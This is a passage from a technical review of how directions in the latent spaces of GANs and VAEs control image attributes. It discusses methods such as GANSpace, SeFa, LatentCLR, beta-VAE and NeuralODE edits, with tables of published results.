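so u is an eigenvector of AᵀA, exactly as in SeFa. Running PCA on BigGAN took Härkönen and colleagues about an hour and a half, and most of the result could have come directly from the weights. The published directions still differ somewhat, because Shen and Zhou also normalize A and include BigGAN's later layers.

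In StyleGAN's W, GANSpace and SeFa can rank directions differently. With the matrix A from the example, suppose the codes w have a standard deviation of 4 along (1, −1)/√2 and 1 along (1, 1)/√2. GANSpace ranks directions only by how much the codes vary along them, so it puts (1, −1)/√2 first. SeFa ranks them only by how strongly the generator responds to a step of fixed length, so it still puts (1, 1)/√2 first, where a step has three times the effect of one along (1, −1)/√2.

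### Directions whose effects a network can tell apart

A direction that passes either test may still change several properties at once. To avoid this, Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for a set of directions with clearly different effects. They reasoned that such directions would interfere less with each other and be more likely to control one property each.

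Their method trains two things together, a matrix whose K columns are the directions and a network called the reconstructor. The generator stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random code z, a direction number k from 1 to K, and an edit strength ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate one image from z and another from z + εn_k, where n_k is column k of the matrix.
3. Show both images to the reconstructor, which guesses k and ε.
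4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error.

The loss is the cross-entropy error in guessing k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in guessing ε. When Voynov and Babenko didn't limit the length of the columns, the columns often grew so long that each edit turned every face or digit into nearly the same image, which made k easy to guess. They therefore fixed the length of each column at 1. Some directions could still collapse in this way, but the ε term discourages it, because the reconstructor can't estimate how far a code has moved if the image stops changing.

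To test the result, Voynov and Babenko measured how often a reconstructor identified the correct direction, and asked eleven people with a background in machine learning whether each direction consistently changed a single, easily understood property. For comparison, they ran both tests on random directions and on the coordinate axes of the latent space, training a new reconstructor for each set.

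| Images | Identified: random | Identified: axes | Identified: learned | Interpretable: random | Interpretable: axes | Interpretable: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 48% | 88% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 89% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 60% | 82% | 90% | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| Objects (BigGAN) | 76% | 66% | 85% | 19% | 66% | 69% |

The learned directions were always the easiest for the reconstructor to identify because training optimized them for this. People judged the learned directions much more interpretable for digits and anime faces, but barely more interpretable than random ones for celebrity faces and barely more than the axes for BigGAN. Directions can also be easy for the reconstructor to identify without being interpretable to people. For anime faces, the reconstructor identified random directions 85% of the time, even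 though people found none of them interpretable.

The number of directions K also affects the result. With K = 15 in BigGAN, people found 30% of the directions interpretable. With K = 120, they found 69% (83 directions) interpretable. Voynov and Babenko explain that a small K makes the guessing too easy, so training does little to make the directions distinct. A large K often produces duplicates.

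The most useful direction the method found was one in BigGAN that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the pixels of generated images as object or background, then trained another network on these labels to find the main object in real photographs. This network's results were competitive with those of other methods that used a similar amount of labelling.

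### Directions with the same effect on every image

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, pursued a similar aim without a reconstructor. They apply K edits to each code in a small batch and record how each edit changes the activations at one layer of the generator. Edit k applied to code i produces the change

f_i^k = G_f(z_i edited by k) − G_f(z_i)

where G_f is the generator up to that layer. The training objective is contrastive, meaning that it pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. For each change f_i^k, the loss is −log(P/Q). P adds up exp(similarity/τ) over the changes that the same edit makes to other codes, and Q does so over the changes that different edits make. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low when an edit changes all images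 in the same way and differently from the other edits.

The edit can be a single fixed vector, the usual kind of latent direction. Yüksel and colleagues also tried computing the direction from the starting code with either a matrix or a small neural network. The neural network version found three different kinds of smile. Training took 12 minutes for 100 directions in StyleGAN2 and 20 minutes for 32 directions in BigGAN.

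To compare LatentCLR with GANSpace and SeFa, Yüksel and colleagues edited 500 StyleGAN2 faces and measured classifier scores for three properties that all three methods had found:

| Edit | Score before | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smile | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Less smile | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| More age | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Less age | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
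| More lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Less lipstick | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Most of the differences are small, and Yüksel and colleagues caution that edit strengths don't convert exactly between methods. SeFa might therefore have scored poorly on removing smiles only because the edit was too small. The scores also don't measure what else changed in the faces.

Yüksel and colleagues then asked 100 people online whether each of the 32 BigGAN directions made a meaningful change. They report that about 80% did, but this figure counts "maybe" as well as "yes". On average, people answered "yes" for 14.4 of the 32 directions, or 45%.

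*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) reports a very different result for smiles. Vali and Bäckström moved 1,000 StyleGAN2 codes in small steps along each method's directions and correlated the steps with scores for seven attributes, scaled so that the seven values add up to 1. GANSpace's "smile" direction scored 0.53 for age and only 0.005 for smile. LatentCLR's scored 0.17 for smile, and SeFa's scored 0.46. The classifiers and range of edit strengths differed from those in the LatentCLR paper, which may explain the conflicting results. Both research teams were also promoting their own methods. The two papers together don't provide a reliable ranking of the methods, and a direction's published name is only a rough guide to its effect.

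### How unsupervised are these methods?

None of the four methods produces names for the directions it finds. Someone has to look at the edited images, work out what each direction does, name the useful ones and discard the rest. The sign is also arbitrary, because if n is an eigenvector then so is −n. A person has to check which of the two adds a smile.

A person using this method has many possible edits to choose from. Härkönen and colleagues built a program with a slider for each component and settings for the first and last layer of the edit. An 18-layer generator has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, which makes more than 87,000 combinations with the 512 components, before choosing an edit strength. People picked the paper's edits by hand, so the edits show that good directions exist among the candidates, but not that a typical candidate is good. Human ratings of complete sets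 of directions, such as those of Voynov and Babenko, are better evidence of how good a typical candidate is.

The same problem arises with directions in image classifiers. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) notes that directions learned without supervision come without names. It names them with Network Dissection, a procedure that compares directions with images in which people have marked the concepts. This avoids inspecting every direction by eye, but it requires labels and can name only the concepts that people marked.

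The mathematical tests also favour some properties over others. GANSpace favours whatever varies most among the codes, and SeFa favours whatever most affects the layers it analyses. The other two methods favour effects that are easy to distinguish. A property that matters to an editor can rank low by all of these criteria. How the training data was prepared also affects which directions are found. Härkönen and colleagues found no component that moves a face sideways, because the faces in the training photographs had all been aligned.

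Vali and Bäckström tried to make candidate directions easier to inspect. They fitted a chain of points through W, so that neighbouring points produce similar images, and used the step from one point to the next as a candidate direction. The images at the two ends of a step show how it is likely to change other images. For example, if they differ only in the angle of the head, the step should rotate the head in other images too. But a person still has to look through the images, and there can be thousands, since the directions for smiles, hair colour and baldness came from a chain of 4,096 points.

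### Current tools for exploring latent spaces

The components found by PCA don't need names if they are used only to make a search smaller. *DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) used PCA to speed up DragGAN, a tool in which the user drags a point in an image to a new position and the program searches for a code that produces the change. It restricted the search to between 64 and 512 principal components. With edits to three layers of W+, the best setting with PCA scored 7.0 on the paper's measure of image similarity per unit of time, compared with 5.7 for the best setting without it. The benefit depended on the step size. At the smallest size, none of the PCA versions reached the target within 150 steps, while ordinary DragGAN reached it in 126.

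Other tools are designed to help people find edits themselves. GANSlider (2022) gives each principal component a slider with preview images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentGandr* that one set of components can't fit every part of a latent space equally well. Their tool divides the space into neighbourhoods, applies PCA separately in each, and displays the results as grids of images. In a generator of wild animal images, six local components described the latent codes more accurately than eight global ones.

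This advantage did not appear in a test with 15 university students, who used LatentGandr and GANSlider to recreate the same six animal pictures. They came about equally close to the targets with both tools, but LatentGandr took more time and interactions. Participants found it easier to choose a starting point with LatentGandr and easier to make fine adjustments with sliders. Some asked for labels describing what the controls did.

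*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a second tool from the same group, which lets users define their own directions. The tool displays thousands of generated images on a map, with similar images close together. To make an ageing direction, the user places one marker over a region of older faces and another over a region of younger ones. The tool then takes the difference between the two groups' mean codes and adds a multiple of it to the code of any chosen face.

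In Li and colleagues' method, the user in effect supplies the labels by picking out a few groups of pictures. In one example, a strong ageing edit also changed a woman's apparent gender. Li and colleagues fixed this by changing the mix of younger faces, much as White fixed a smile direction by balancing the data. They demonstrated the method on faces, cats and chairs, but their only user study was a 40-minute session with one engineer designing folding structures, so there is little evidence yet on how well other people can use it to edit images.

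## When do straight lines in latent space match single concepts?

Adding a fixed vector to a latent code works well under two conditions. The vector must have much the same effect on every image, and that effect must involve only one concept. A vector that adds both a smile and long hair to every face meets the first condition but not the second. Research on the first condition starts with the geometry of very small steps.

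### The effect of a small step

For a small enough step, a smooth generator behaves like a linear map. The matrix of this map is the Jacobian, J. It has one row for each colour value in the image and one column for each coordinate of the code. Each entry is the rate at which that colour value changes as that coordinate increases. A small step δ gives

G(z + δ) ≈ G(z) + Jδ

so the squared size of the change in the image is

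‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

Mathematicians call JᵀJ a metric, because it converts steps in the latent space into distances between images.

The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ shows which small latent steps change the image most. The columns of V are perpendicular latent directions, and the columns of U are the perpendicular image changes they produce. A small step along a column of V changes the image by the step's length times the matching singular value in Σ. The columns of V are also the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. SeFa makes the same calculation for the first layer alone, with A in place of J.

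Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, use a small linear decoder that is easy to check by hand. It turns a code (x, y) into the three values (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y), so

J = [[4, 1], [−3, 1], [5, −1]] and JᵀJ = [[50, −4], [−4, 3]]

A step of 0.1 along x changes the output by 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71, while the same step along y changes it by 0.17. The directions with the largest and smallest effects are about 5 degrees from the x and y axes.

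This decoder is linear, so J is the same at every code. In a real generator J varies, and a direction that has a large effect on one face might have a small effect on another. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) found that the variation is limited. The metrics at different codes were highly correlated, so one average metric could be used for a whole latent space. Moving along the leading eigenvectors changed different starting images in similar, recognisable ways. This helps explain why methods such as GANSpace can find one set of directions for all images.

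### Shortest paths between images

The metric also gives the length of a longer path. If γ(t) is a path through the latent space and γ′(t) is its velocity, the generated image changes along the path by a total of

L = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t) ) dt

A geodesic is a path that is locally as short as possible by this measure. If the metric is the same everywhere, geodesics are straight lines in the latent space. If it varies, a geodesic may bend to avoid regions where the image changes quickly.

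Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, computed geodesics for VAEs. They fixed two latent codes and adjusted a chain of codes between them to minimize the sum of squared differences between images generated from neighbouring codes. They trained VAEs with 32-dimensional codes on CelebA and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The surfaces formed by the generated images had surprisingly little curvature, and straight lines in latent space came close to geodesics.

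A surface can have no curvature in this sense without being a plane. Rolling up a sheet of paper doesn't change distances along the paper, so a straight line drawn on it is still a shortest path. The images can therefore vary in a complicated way while straight latent paths remain efficient.

However, Shao and colleagues tested only one VAE architecture on real photographs, and they measured distance by comparing pixels. A short path avoids unnecessary changes, but it can still change more than one concept. For example, a geodesic from a smiling woman to an unsmiling man changes both gender and expression.

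The choice of metric also matters. Some VAE decoders output a standard deviation for each pixel as well as a mean. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) shows that the expected metric is then the sum of JᵀJ for the means and JᵀJ for the standard deviations, so a path is longer if the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly along it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses the same geometry, averaged over several decoders, to compute curved paths for activation steering.

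### Why W can be straighter than Z

Karras and colleagues give an example of why straight lines may work badly in StyleGAN's space Z. The training photographs in their example vary in masculinity and hair length but include no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no gaps, and every code must produce a plausible face. The generator therefore has to map Z to faces without leaving a region for long-haired men, which bends the paths along which only one of the two properties changes.

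W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be and place the other combinations on a straighter grid. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this arrangement because realistic images should be easier to generate from it. However, a straight line in W can cross the gap, where the generator has had no training.

To test this, they introduced perceptual path length. For two random codes w₁ and w₂, let w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂. The path length in W is

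E[ d( g(w(t)), g(w(t + ε)) ) / ε² ]

where g is the synthesis network, t is a random position between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d compares the two images' activations in an image classifier, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. In Z, the path is a spherical interpolation instead of a straight line.

Because d grows with the square of a small change, the quotient is approximately vᵀJᵀJv, where v is the path's velocity and J is the Jacobian of the weighted activations. Despite its name, the measure is therefore an average squared speed, which penalizes uneven paths. An image that changes at speed 1 throughout has an average square of 1, while one that stays still for half the path and changes at speed 2 for the other half has an average square of 2, even though the total change is the same.

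Karras and colleagues measured this for several generators of faces. They also fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 attributes and combined the errors into a separability score, for which 1 is perfect:

| Generator | Space | Path length, whole path | Path length, ends only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8 mapping layers | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
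| Traditional, 8 mapping layers | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, 2 mapping layers | W | 217.8 | 199.9 | 6.25 |
| Style-based, 8 mapping layers | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Lower is better in every column. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator produced a W that was smoother than the original Z, but the new Z was much worse, as if the distortion had moved into the mapping network. In W, path lengths are shorter when measured at the ends of the path than along all of it, which fits the idea that straight lines cross gaps between the sampled codes.

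StyleGAN's shorter paths are due at least partly to the random noise added to each layer, which supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs. An earlier version of the style-based generator had the mapping network but not the noise, and its path length in W was 446.2, slightly longer than the traditional generator's in Z. When Karras and colleagues added the noise, the path length fell to 200.5. The mapping network had a clearer effect on separability, which kept improving as the network became deeper.

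### Training for even steps

Path length later became part of the training itself. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN2, had noticed that images with low path lengths tended to look better. They suggested that a generator improves its average output by stretching the regions of W that give good images, which squeezes the bad images into small regions where the picture changes rapidly. To discourage this, they added a penalty:

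E[ (‖Jᵀy‖ − a)² ]

Here y is an image of random noise and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. Computing the whole Jacobian would be too slow, but ordinary training software can compute Jᵀy directly as the gradient of the single number g(w)·y. In high dimensions, the penalty is smallest when JᵀJ is the same multiple of the identity matrix at every code. A step of a given length in W then changes the image by the same amount, whatever the step's direction and starting point.

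On faces, the penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 with almost no effect on image quality. On cars, it reduced the path length from 981.6 to 651.2, but the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 2.83 to 3.43. Photographs of cars vary more than aligned faces do, and forcing the steps to be even reduced image quality. The penalty also made it considerably easier to find a latent code that reproduces a given image.

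A latent space can have even steps without its directions matching single concepts. If JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity, where J is the generator's Jacobian, equal steps in every direction change the image by the same amount. The metric then gives no reason to prefer a direction that changes only the smile over one that mixes smile and pose. In practice, training satisfies this condition only approximately.

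### β-VAE and the hope of one concept per axis

Another line of research tries to train models in which each coordinate of the code already controls one concept. An editor could then change a smile by changing a single number. The best-known method is β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the second term of the VAE objective by a number β, usually greater than 1:

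L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty on coordinates that carry information. Suppose the encoder gives a coordinate a standard deviation of 0.1, and the coordinate's mean has a variance of 0.99 across images. The average penalty for that coordinate is then ½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − log 0.01), or about 2.3. With β = 4 it is about 9.2, so the coordinate must improve the reconstruction four times as much to offset the penalty. If a coordinate doesn't improve it enough, the encoder sets its mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. The coordinate is then pure noise, and the decoder ignores it.

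The heavier penalty also pushes the codes towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent. Researchers hoped that independent coordinates would match independent properties of the data, such as the position and colour of an object. They do in some published examples. Rolínek and colleagues reproduce one in which changing a single coordinate of a β-VAE turns a face from side to side.

### Why images alone can't determine the axes

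Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this hope can't be justified from the images alone. The argument is simplest for Gaussian codes. Suppose that a model has a two-number code in which z₁ controls only the smile and z₂ controls only the pose. Rotate the code by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

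The new coordinates each have variance ½ + ½ = 1 and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so the new code is also a standard Gaussian. A second generator can take this new code and rotate it back before generating the image. The two generators produce the same distribution of images, but changing one coordinate in the second alters both smile and pose. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which generator is disentangled.

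The theorem covers any prior with independent coordinates that has a density, not just Gaussians. For such a prior, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the distribution of codes while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. With uniform coordinates, for example, one can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector and convert each coordinate back to a uniform. Similar results were already known in independent component analysis, the statistical problem of separating mixed signals.

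A rotation is a minor problem for editing with latent directions, because it keeps straight lines straight. The smile direction still exists in the second generator, and an editor can find it using labels. But some maps that preserve the Gaussian bend lines. One such map turns each code around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Every code keeps its length and the overall distribution stays the same, but most straight lines become curves. The distribution of images therefore doesn't guarantee even that a concept has a straight direction. If a concept does have one, the reason must lie in the architecture, the training method or the structure of the data.

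Locatello and colleagues call such influences inductive biases. Their theorem shows that no method works for every possible generative model, but a method may still work on real data if its biases suit that data.

### What 12,600 models showed

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested whether existing biases are good enough by training models with six methods on seven data sets. The methods were β-VAE; AnnealedVAE, which lets more information through the code as training proceeds; and FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalize dependence between coordinates in different ways. Each method ran on each data set with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All had ten latent coordinates and the same convolutional architecture.

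The data sets contained simple images of objects with known properties, so Locatello and colleagues could compare each coordinate with those properties. They used six disentanglement measures. One of them, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a property and subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger. The gap is large when only one coordinate carries much information about the property.

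On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones, and no method was consistently the best.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise successful runs without labels, whether from the reconstruction error, the KL penalty or other quantities. They also used labels to choose settings, then tested those settings with new seeds, data sets and measures. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed as well.

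Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of randomly drawn codes less dependent on each other, as intended. However, they made the coordinates of the codes' means more dependent on each other, except in one version of DIP-VAE. People usually use the mean as an image's code, so a model can meet its training objective without providing independent controls for editing.

The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled. Both versions tested only VAEs on simple images. They show that unsupervised training doesn't reliably give one concept per axis, but they didn't test whether single concepts matched straight lines in other directions.

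### How a VAE's noise favours certain axes

The VAE objective appears to treat all rotations of the latent space equally, so β-VAE's successes need an explanation. Rolínek and colleagues traced them to the encoder, which outputs one standard deviation per coordinate. The noise in each coordinate is therefore independent of the noise in the others, which means the encoder's distribution has a diagonal covariance matrix. This choice simplifies the calculations, but it also makes the coordinate axes special.

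The argument starts from the error that the noise causes. If ε is the noise added to a code and c_j is column j of the decoder's Jacobian, the average squared change in the image is

E‖Jε‖² = Σ σ_j² ‖c_j‖²

The KL penalty discourages small values of σ_j, which in effect limits the total precision the encoder can divide among the coordinates. The encoder should give the most precision to the coordinates that affect the image most.

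For the small decoder above, the error is 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². If the penalty fixes the product σ_x²σ_y² at 1, the error is smallest when both terms are equal, at 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to compensate leaves the noiseless outputs unchanged, but the error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y², and its minimum rises to about 52.4. The rotated version is worse because both coordinates now affect the output strongly, so imprecision in either one adds substantial error.

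In general, the minimum depends on the product of the lengths of J's columns. Rotating the code can change the columns' lengths and the angles between them, but not the volume of the box they span, so the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. In the example, a further rotation of about 5 degrees makes them perpendicular and lowers the minimum from 24.5 to 23.2. Perpendicular columns make JᵀJ diagonal, so the coordinate axes line up with the singular vectors of J. Rolínek and colleagues describe this as local PCA, since the axes match the directions in which the image varies most around each code.

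To test the explanation, they trained a version of β-VAE whose encoder could output any covariance matrix. This removes the special status of the axes. They also trained a plain autoencoder, which adds no noise. The table gives a disentanglement score from 0 to 1 and a measure of how far the axes are from the singular vectors, where 0 is perfect alignment:

| Data | Measure | β-VAE | β-VAE, any covariance | Plain autoencoder |
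|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | Disentanglement | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | Misalignment | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Square, mapped linearly | Disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, mapped linearly | Misalignment | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Square, mapped non-linearly | Disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Square, mapped non-linearly | Misalignment | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

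Removing the diagonal restriction made both measures worse on every data set, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But a score of 0.33 on simple shapes is still low, and scores varied considerably between runs.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the diagonal covariance is an inductive bias. It helps when the data's properties change the image in perpendicular ways and by different amounts. If two properties have equally large effects, as horizontal and vertical movement might, rotating their axes doesn't change the training loss, so the axes the model learns can depend on the random seed. If a smile and a change of lighting affect many of the same pixels, perpendicular axes will mix them. StyleGAN2's penalty, by contrast, pushes all directions towards equally large effects, so it doesn't favour any axis.

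### What labels and video add

Labels can identify a concept's direction when the images alone can't. Suppose each image in the smile-and-pose example is labeled by whether the original z₁ is positive. In the original code, the difference between the two class means is about (1.6, 0). In the rotated code, this vector is turned by 45 degrees and points in the new smile direction. Labels can also show that a concept doesn't follow a straight line. If the map has bent the boundary between smiling and unsmiling faces, a linear classifier will make errors that a more flexible one avoids.

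Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. Locatello and colleagues point to three weaker kinds of information that might make the axes identifiable: the results of interacting with a scene, knowledge that certain images belong together, and the order of frames in a video. For example, two photographs of the same person should have the same values in the coordinates for identity. A rotation that mixed identity with pose would break this rule.

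Video can help distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. Suppose that z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while z₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1, and that the two are independent at all times. After the 45-degree rotation, z₁′ and z₂′ are still uncorrelated within a frame, but the covariance between z₁′ in one frame and z₂′ in the next is ½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4. Only the original axes, apart from their order and sign, give coordinates that are also uncorrelated across frames. If both properties changed at the same rate, this covariance would be zero and video would not help.

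To use these sources of information, someone must choose the labels or groups, and the assumptions about them must be true. Computing a direction from labels, as described earlier, applies the same principle in a more limited way, since it recovers one named direction without identifying every axis.

### When an edit needs to curve

Labels let researchers test directly whether a straight edit is good enough. In *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) compared straight and curved edits in StyleGAN2's W space. They suspected that straight edits had looked so successful because most studies used faces.

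A curved edit recomputes the direction as the code moves:

dw/dt = f(w) / ‖f(w)‖

Here f is a small neural network and t is the distance travelled. If f is constant, the path is a straight line and the edit is an ordinary latent direction. Otherwise, the edit can move two faces in different directions, and the direction can change along a single face's path. A model that defines a path by such an equation is called a neural ordinary differential equation (NeuralODE).

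Khrulkov and colleagues trained a separate f for each attribute, which took about 30 minutes on one GPU. A classifier scored the image at the end of the path, and the training loss rewarded a change in the chosen attribute and penalized changes in the others. They also trained a constant f with the same loss. Without this comparison, a curved edit could beat InterFaceGAN just by having a better training objective.

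The first experiments used two sets of computer-generated images of robotic arms, MPI3D and Isaac3D. Seven known attributes fully determine each image in MPI3D, and nine do in Isaac3D. Curved edits controlled every tested attribute well and mostly preserved the others. For many attributes, straight edits either failed on some starting images or changed other attributes more than curved edits did.

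For faces and natural landscapes, 21 people compared pairs of edits. They chose the one that better achieved the requested change and the one that better preserved the original image. The table gives the advantage of curved edits in percentage points:

| Curved edits compared with | Faces: change | Faces: preservation | Landscapes: change | Landscapes: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 | +47 | −20 |
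| Straight direction with the same training | +10 | +5 | +48 | +31 |

On faces, the curved paths' advantage in making the requested change fell from 34 points to 10 when the straight direction had the same training. Most of the improvement over InterFaceGAN therefore seems to have come from the training loss. On landscapes, better training didn't help the straight edits catch up, which is much stronger evidence that the paths need to curve. InterFaceGAN preserved landscapes better, but this is misleading because its edits often made no visible change.

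The results also depended on what was being changed. For lush vegetation, straight edits tended to make the landscape greener, while curved edits added trees and grass. For smiles and bushy eyebrows, which are small, local changes, InterFaceGAN did as well as the curved edits. Grey hair was harder, perhaps because it appears with older faces in the training photographs.

Khrulkov and colleagues also examined the simplest version of f, Aw + b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector. If A is zero, the path is straight. They estimated how many dimensions A affects and compared this with how much better curved edits did in the human ratings. The rank correlation across face attributes was 0.41, so this measure predicts only roughly which edits need a curve.

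### Are VAE latent spaces better structured than GAN ones?

François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* has taught many programmers that VAEs suit this kind of editing better than GANs. *Generating images with variational autoencoders*, gaussian37's online notes on an earlier edition, repeats the claim that GAN latent spaces may have less structure and continuity. The current edition drops GANs because diffusion models have largely replaced them, but its chapter *Image generation* still gives the reasoning for favouring VAEs. The noise added during training forces nearby codes to produce similar images, and in a space with few dimensions, this continuity forces every direction to have a meaning.

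The first half of this argument is partly right. A GAN's generator is normally continuous too, so a small enough step always produces a similar image. But the VAE's loss includes the error E‖Jε‖², which penalizes rapid changes in the decoded image. A plain GAN has no such term, though StyleGAN2 adds a comparable penalty.

Locatello and colleagues tested only VAEs, and in many of them even the coordinate axes did not each match a single concept. A VAE's diagonal noise does favour some axes over others, a bias that a plain GAN lacks. This helps someone who edits by changing one coordinate, but it matters less to someone who computes directions from labels.

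Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, provide a more direct test. They asked whether a single matrix M could convert the codes of one face model into the codes of another. If it can, then

M(z + αn) = Mz + αMn

so a direction n in the first model becomes the direction Mn in the second, and straight edits in one correspond to straight edits in the other.

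They trained a basic VAE and a basic GAN with 64-number codes, and a more advanced VAE with 150. They then chose about 150 varied photographs, found each one's code in two models (using an extra network for the GAN) and fitted M by linear regression. Finally, they converted codes with M, generated images from them in the second model and compared these with the original photographs:

| Codes mapped | Image error before mapping | Image error after mapping | Error in the code |
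|---|---|---|---|
| From a VAE to another VAE | 0.0073 | 0.0103 | 0.03 |
| From a VAE to a GAN | 0.0073 | 0.0339 | 0.49 |
| From a GAN to a VAE | 0.0284 | 0.0254 | 0.50 |
| From a GAN to another GAN | 0.0284 | 0.0335 | 0.43 |

All errors are mean squared errors. "Before mapping" means the first model's own reconstruction of the photograph. For comparison, the average error between two random CelebA photographs is 0.116.

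Mapping a VAE's codes to a GAN gave almost the same image error as mapping one GAN's codes to another, 0.0339 against 0.0335. Much of this error probably comes from the GAN's difficulty in reproducing photographs, since its own reconstructions had an error of 0.0284. Mapping the GAN's codes to the VAE gave a slightly lower error than the GAN's own reconstructions. These results count against the idea that GAN codes are fundamentally less orderly than VAE codes.

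Asperti and Tonelli also mapped StyleGAN's W to the latent space of their advanced VAE. Images decoded from the mapped codes differed from the VAE's best reconstructions by only 0.014. Mapping from the VAE to W gave an error of 0.076, although the mapped faces still looked similar to the originals. They fitted both maps on faces generated by StyleGAN because StyleGAN could not reproduce many of the real photographs.

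Asperti and Tonelli conclude that VAEs and GANs share the same space, which is a stronger claim than their results support. If each coordinate of a GAN's code has a variance of about 1, an error of 0.43 to 0.49 means that the linear map M misses nearly half of the variation in the code. The images still match fairly well because squared pixel error mostly reflects background, pose and overall colour. A smile affects few pixels, so a map could lose it and still have a low error. White found that a smile direction classified faces much more accurately in a VAE than in a GAN. Asperti and Tonelli didn't test whether a smile direction from one model still adds a smile after M maps it into the other.

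## Why does editing one attribute change others?

An edit meant to make a face older often adds glasses too. Such side effects are called entanglement, and they have at least three causes. The training photographs may contain a correlation, such as older people wearing glasses more often, which a good generator reproduces. The labels or classifiers used to find or test a direction may be biased. The generator itself may also couple the two properties, so that changing one changes the other.

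The causes need different remedies. Balancing the labels, as White did for smiles and gender, removes a correlation from the examples, and better labels remove a bias. Neither helps much if the generator couples the properties. The causes are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers often use the same classifier to label examples for a direction and to test the direction's effects.

### Correlated attributes in InterFaceGAN

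Shen and colleagues compared five attributes in PGGAN in two ways. They computed the cosine between each pair of latent directions, and they computed the correlation between each pair of classifier scores across the generated faces. Three attributes were closely related:

| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
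| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The positive directions pointed toward older faces, male faces and faces with glasses. Pose and smile were nearly independent of every other attribute, with all cosines between -0.10 and 0.10. Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the training data, CelebA-HQ, a set of real photographs in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

The two columns are similar for a mathematical reason. Suppose that two attribute scores are proportional to n₁·z and n₂·z, where n₁ and n₂ have length 1 and z is a standard Gaussian code. The covariance matrix of z is the identity, so the correlation between the scores is

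n₁ᵀ E[zzᵀ] n₂ = n₁·n₂

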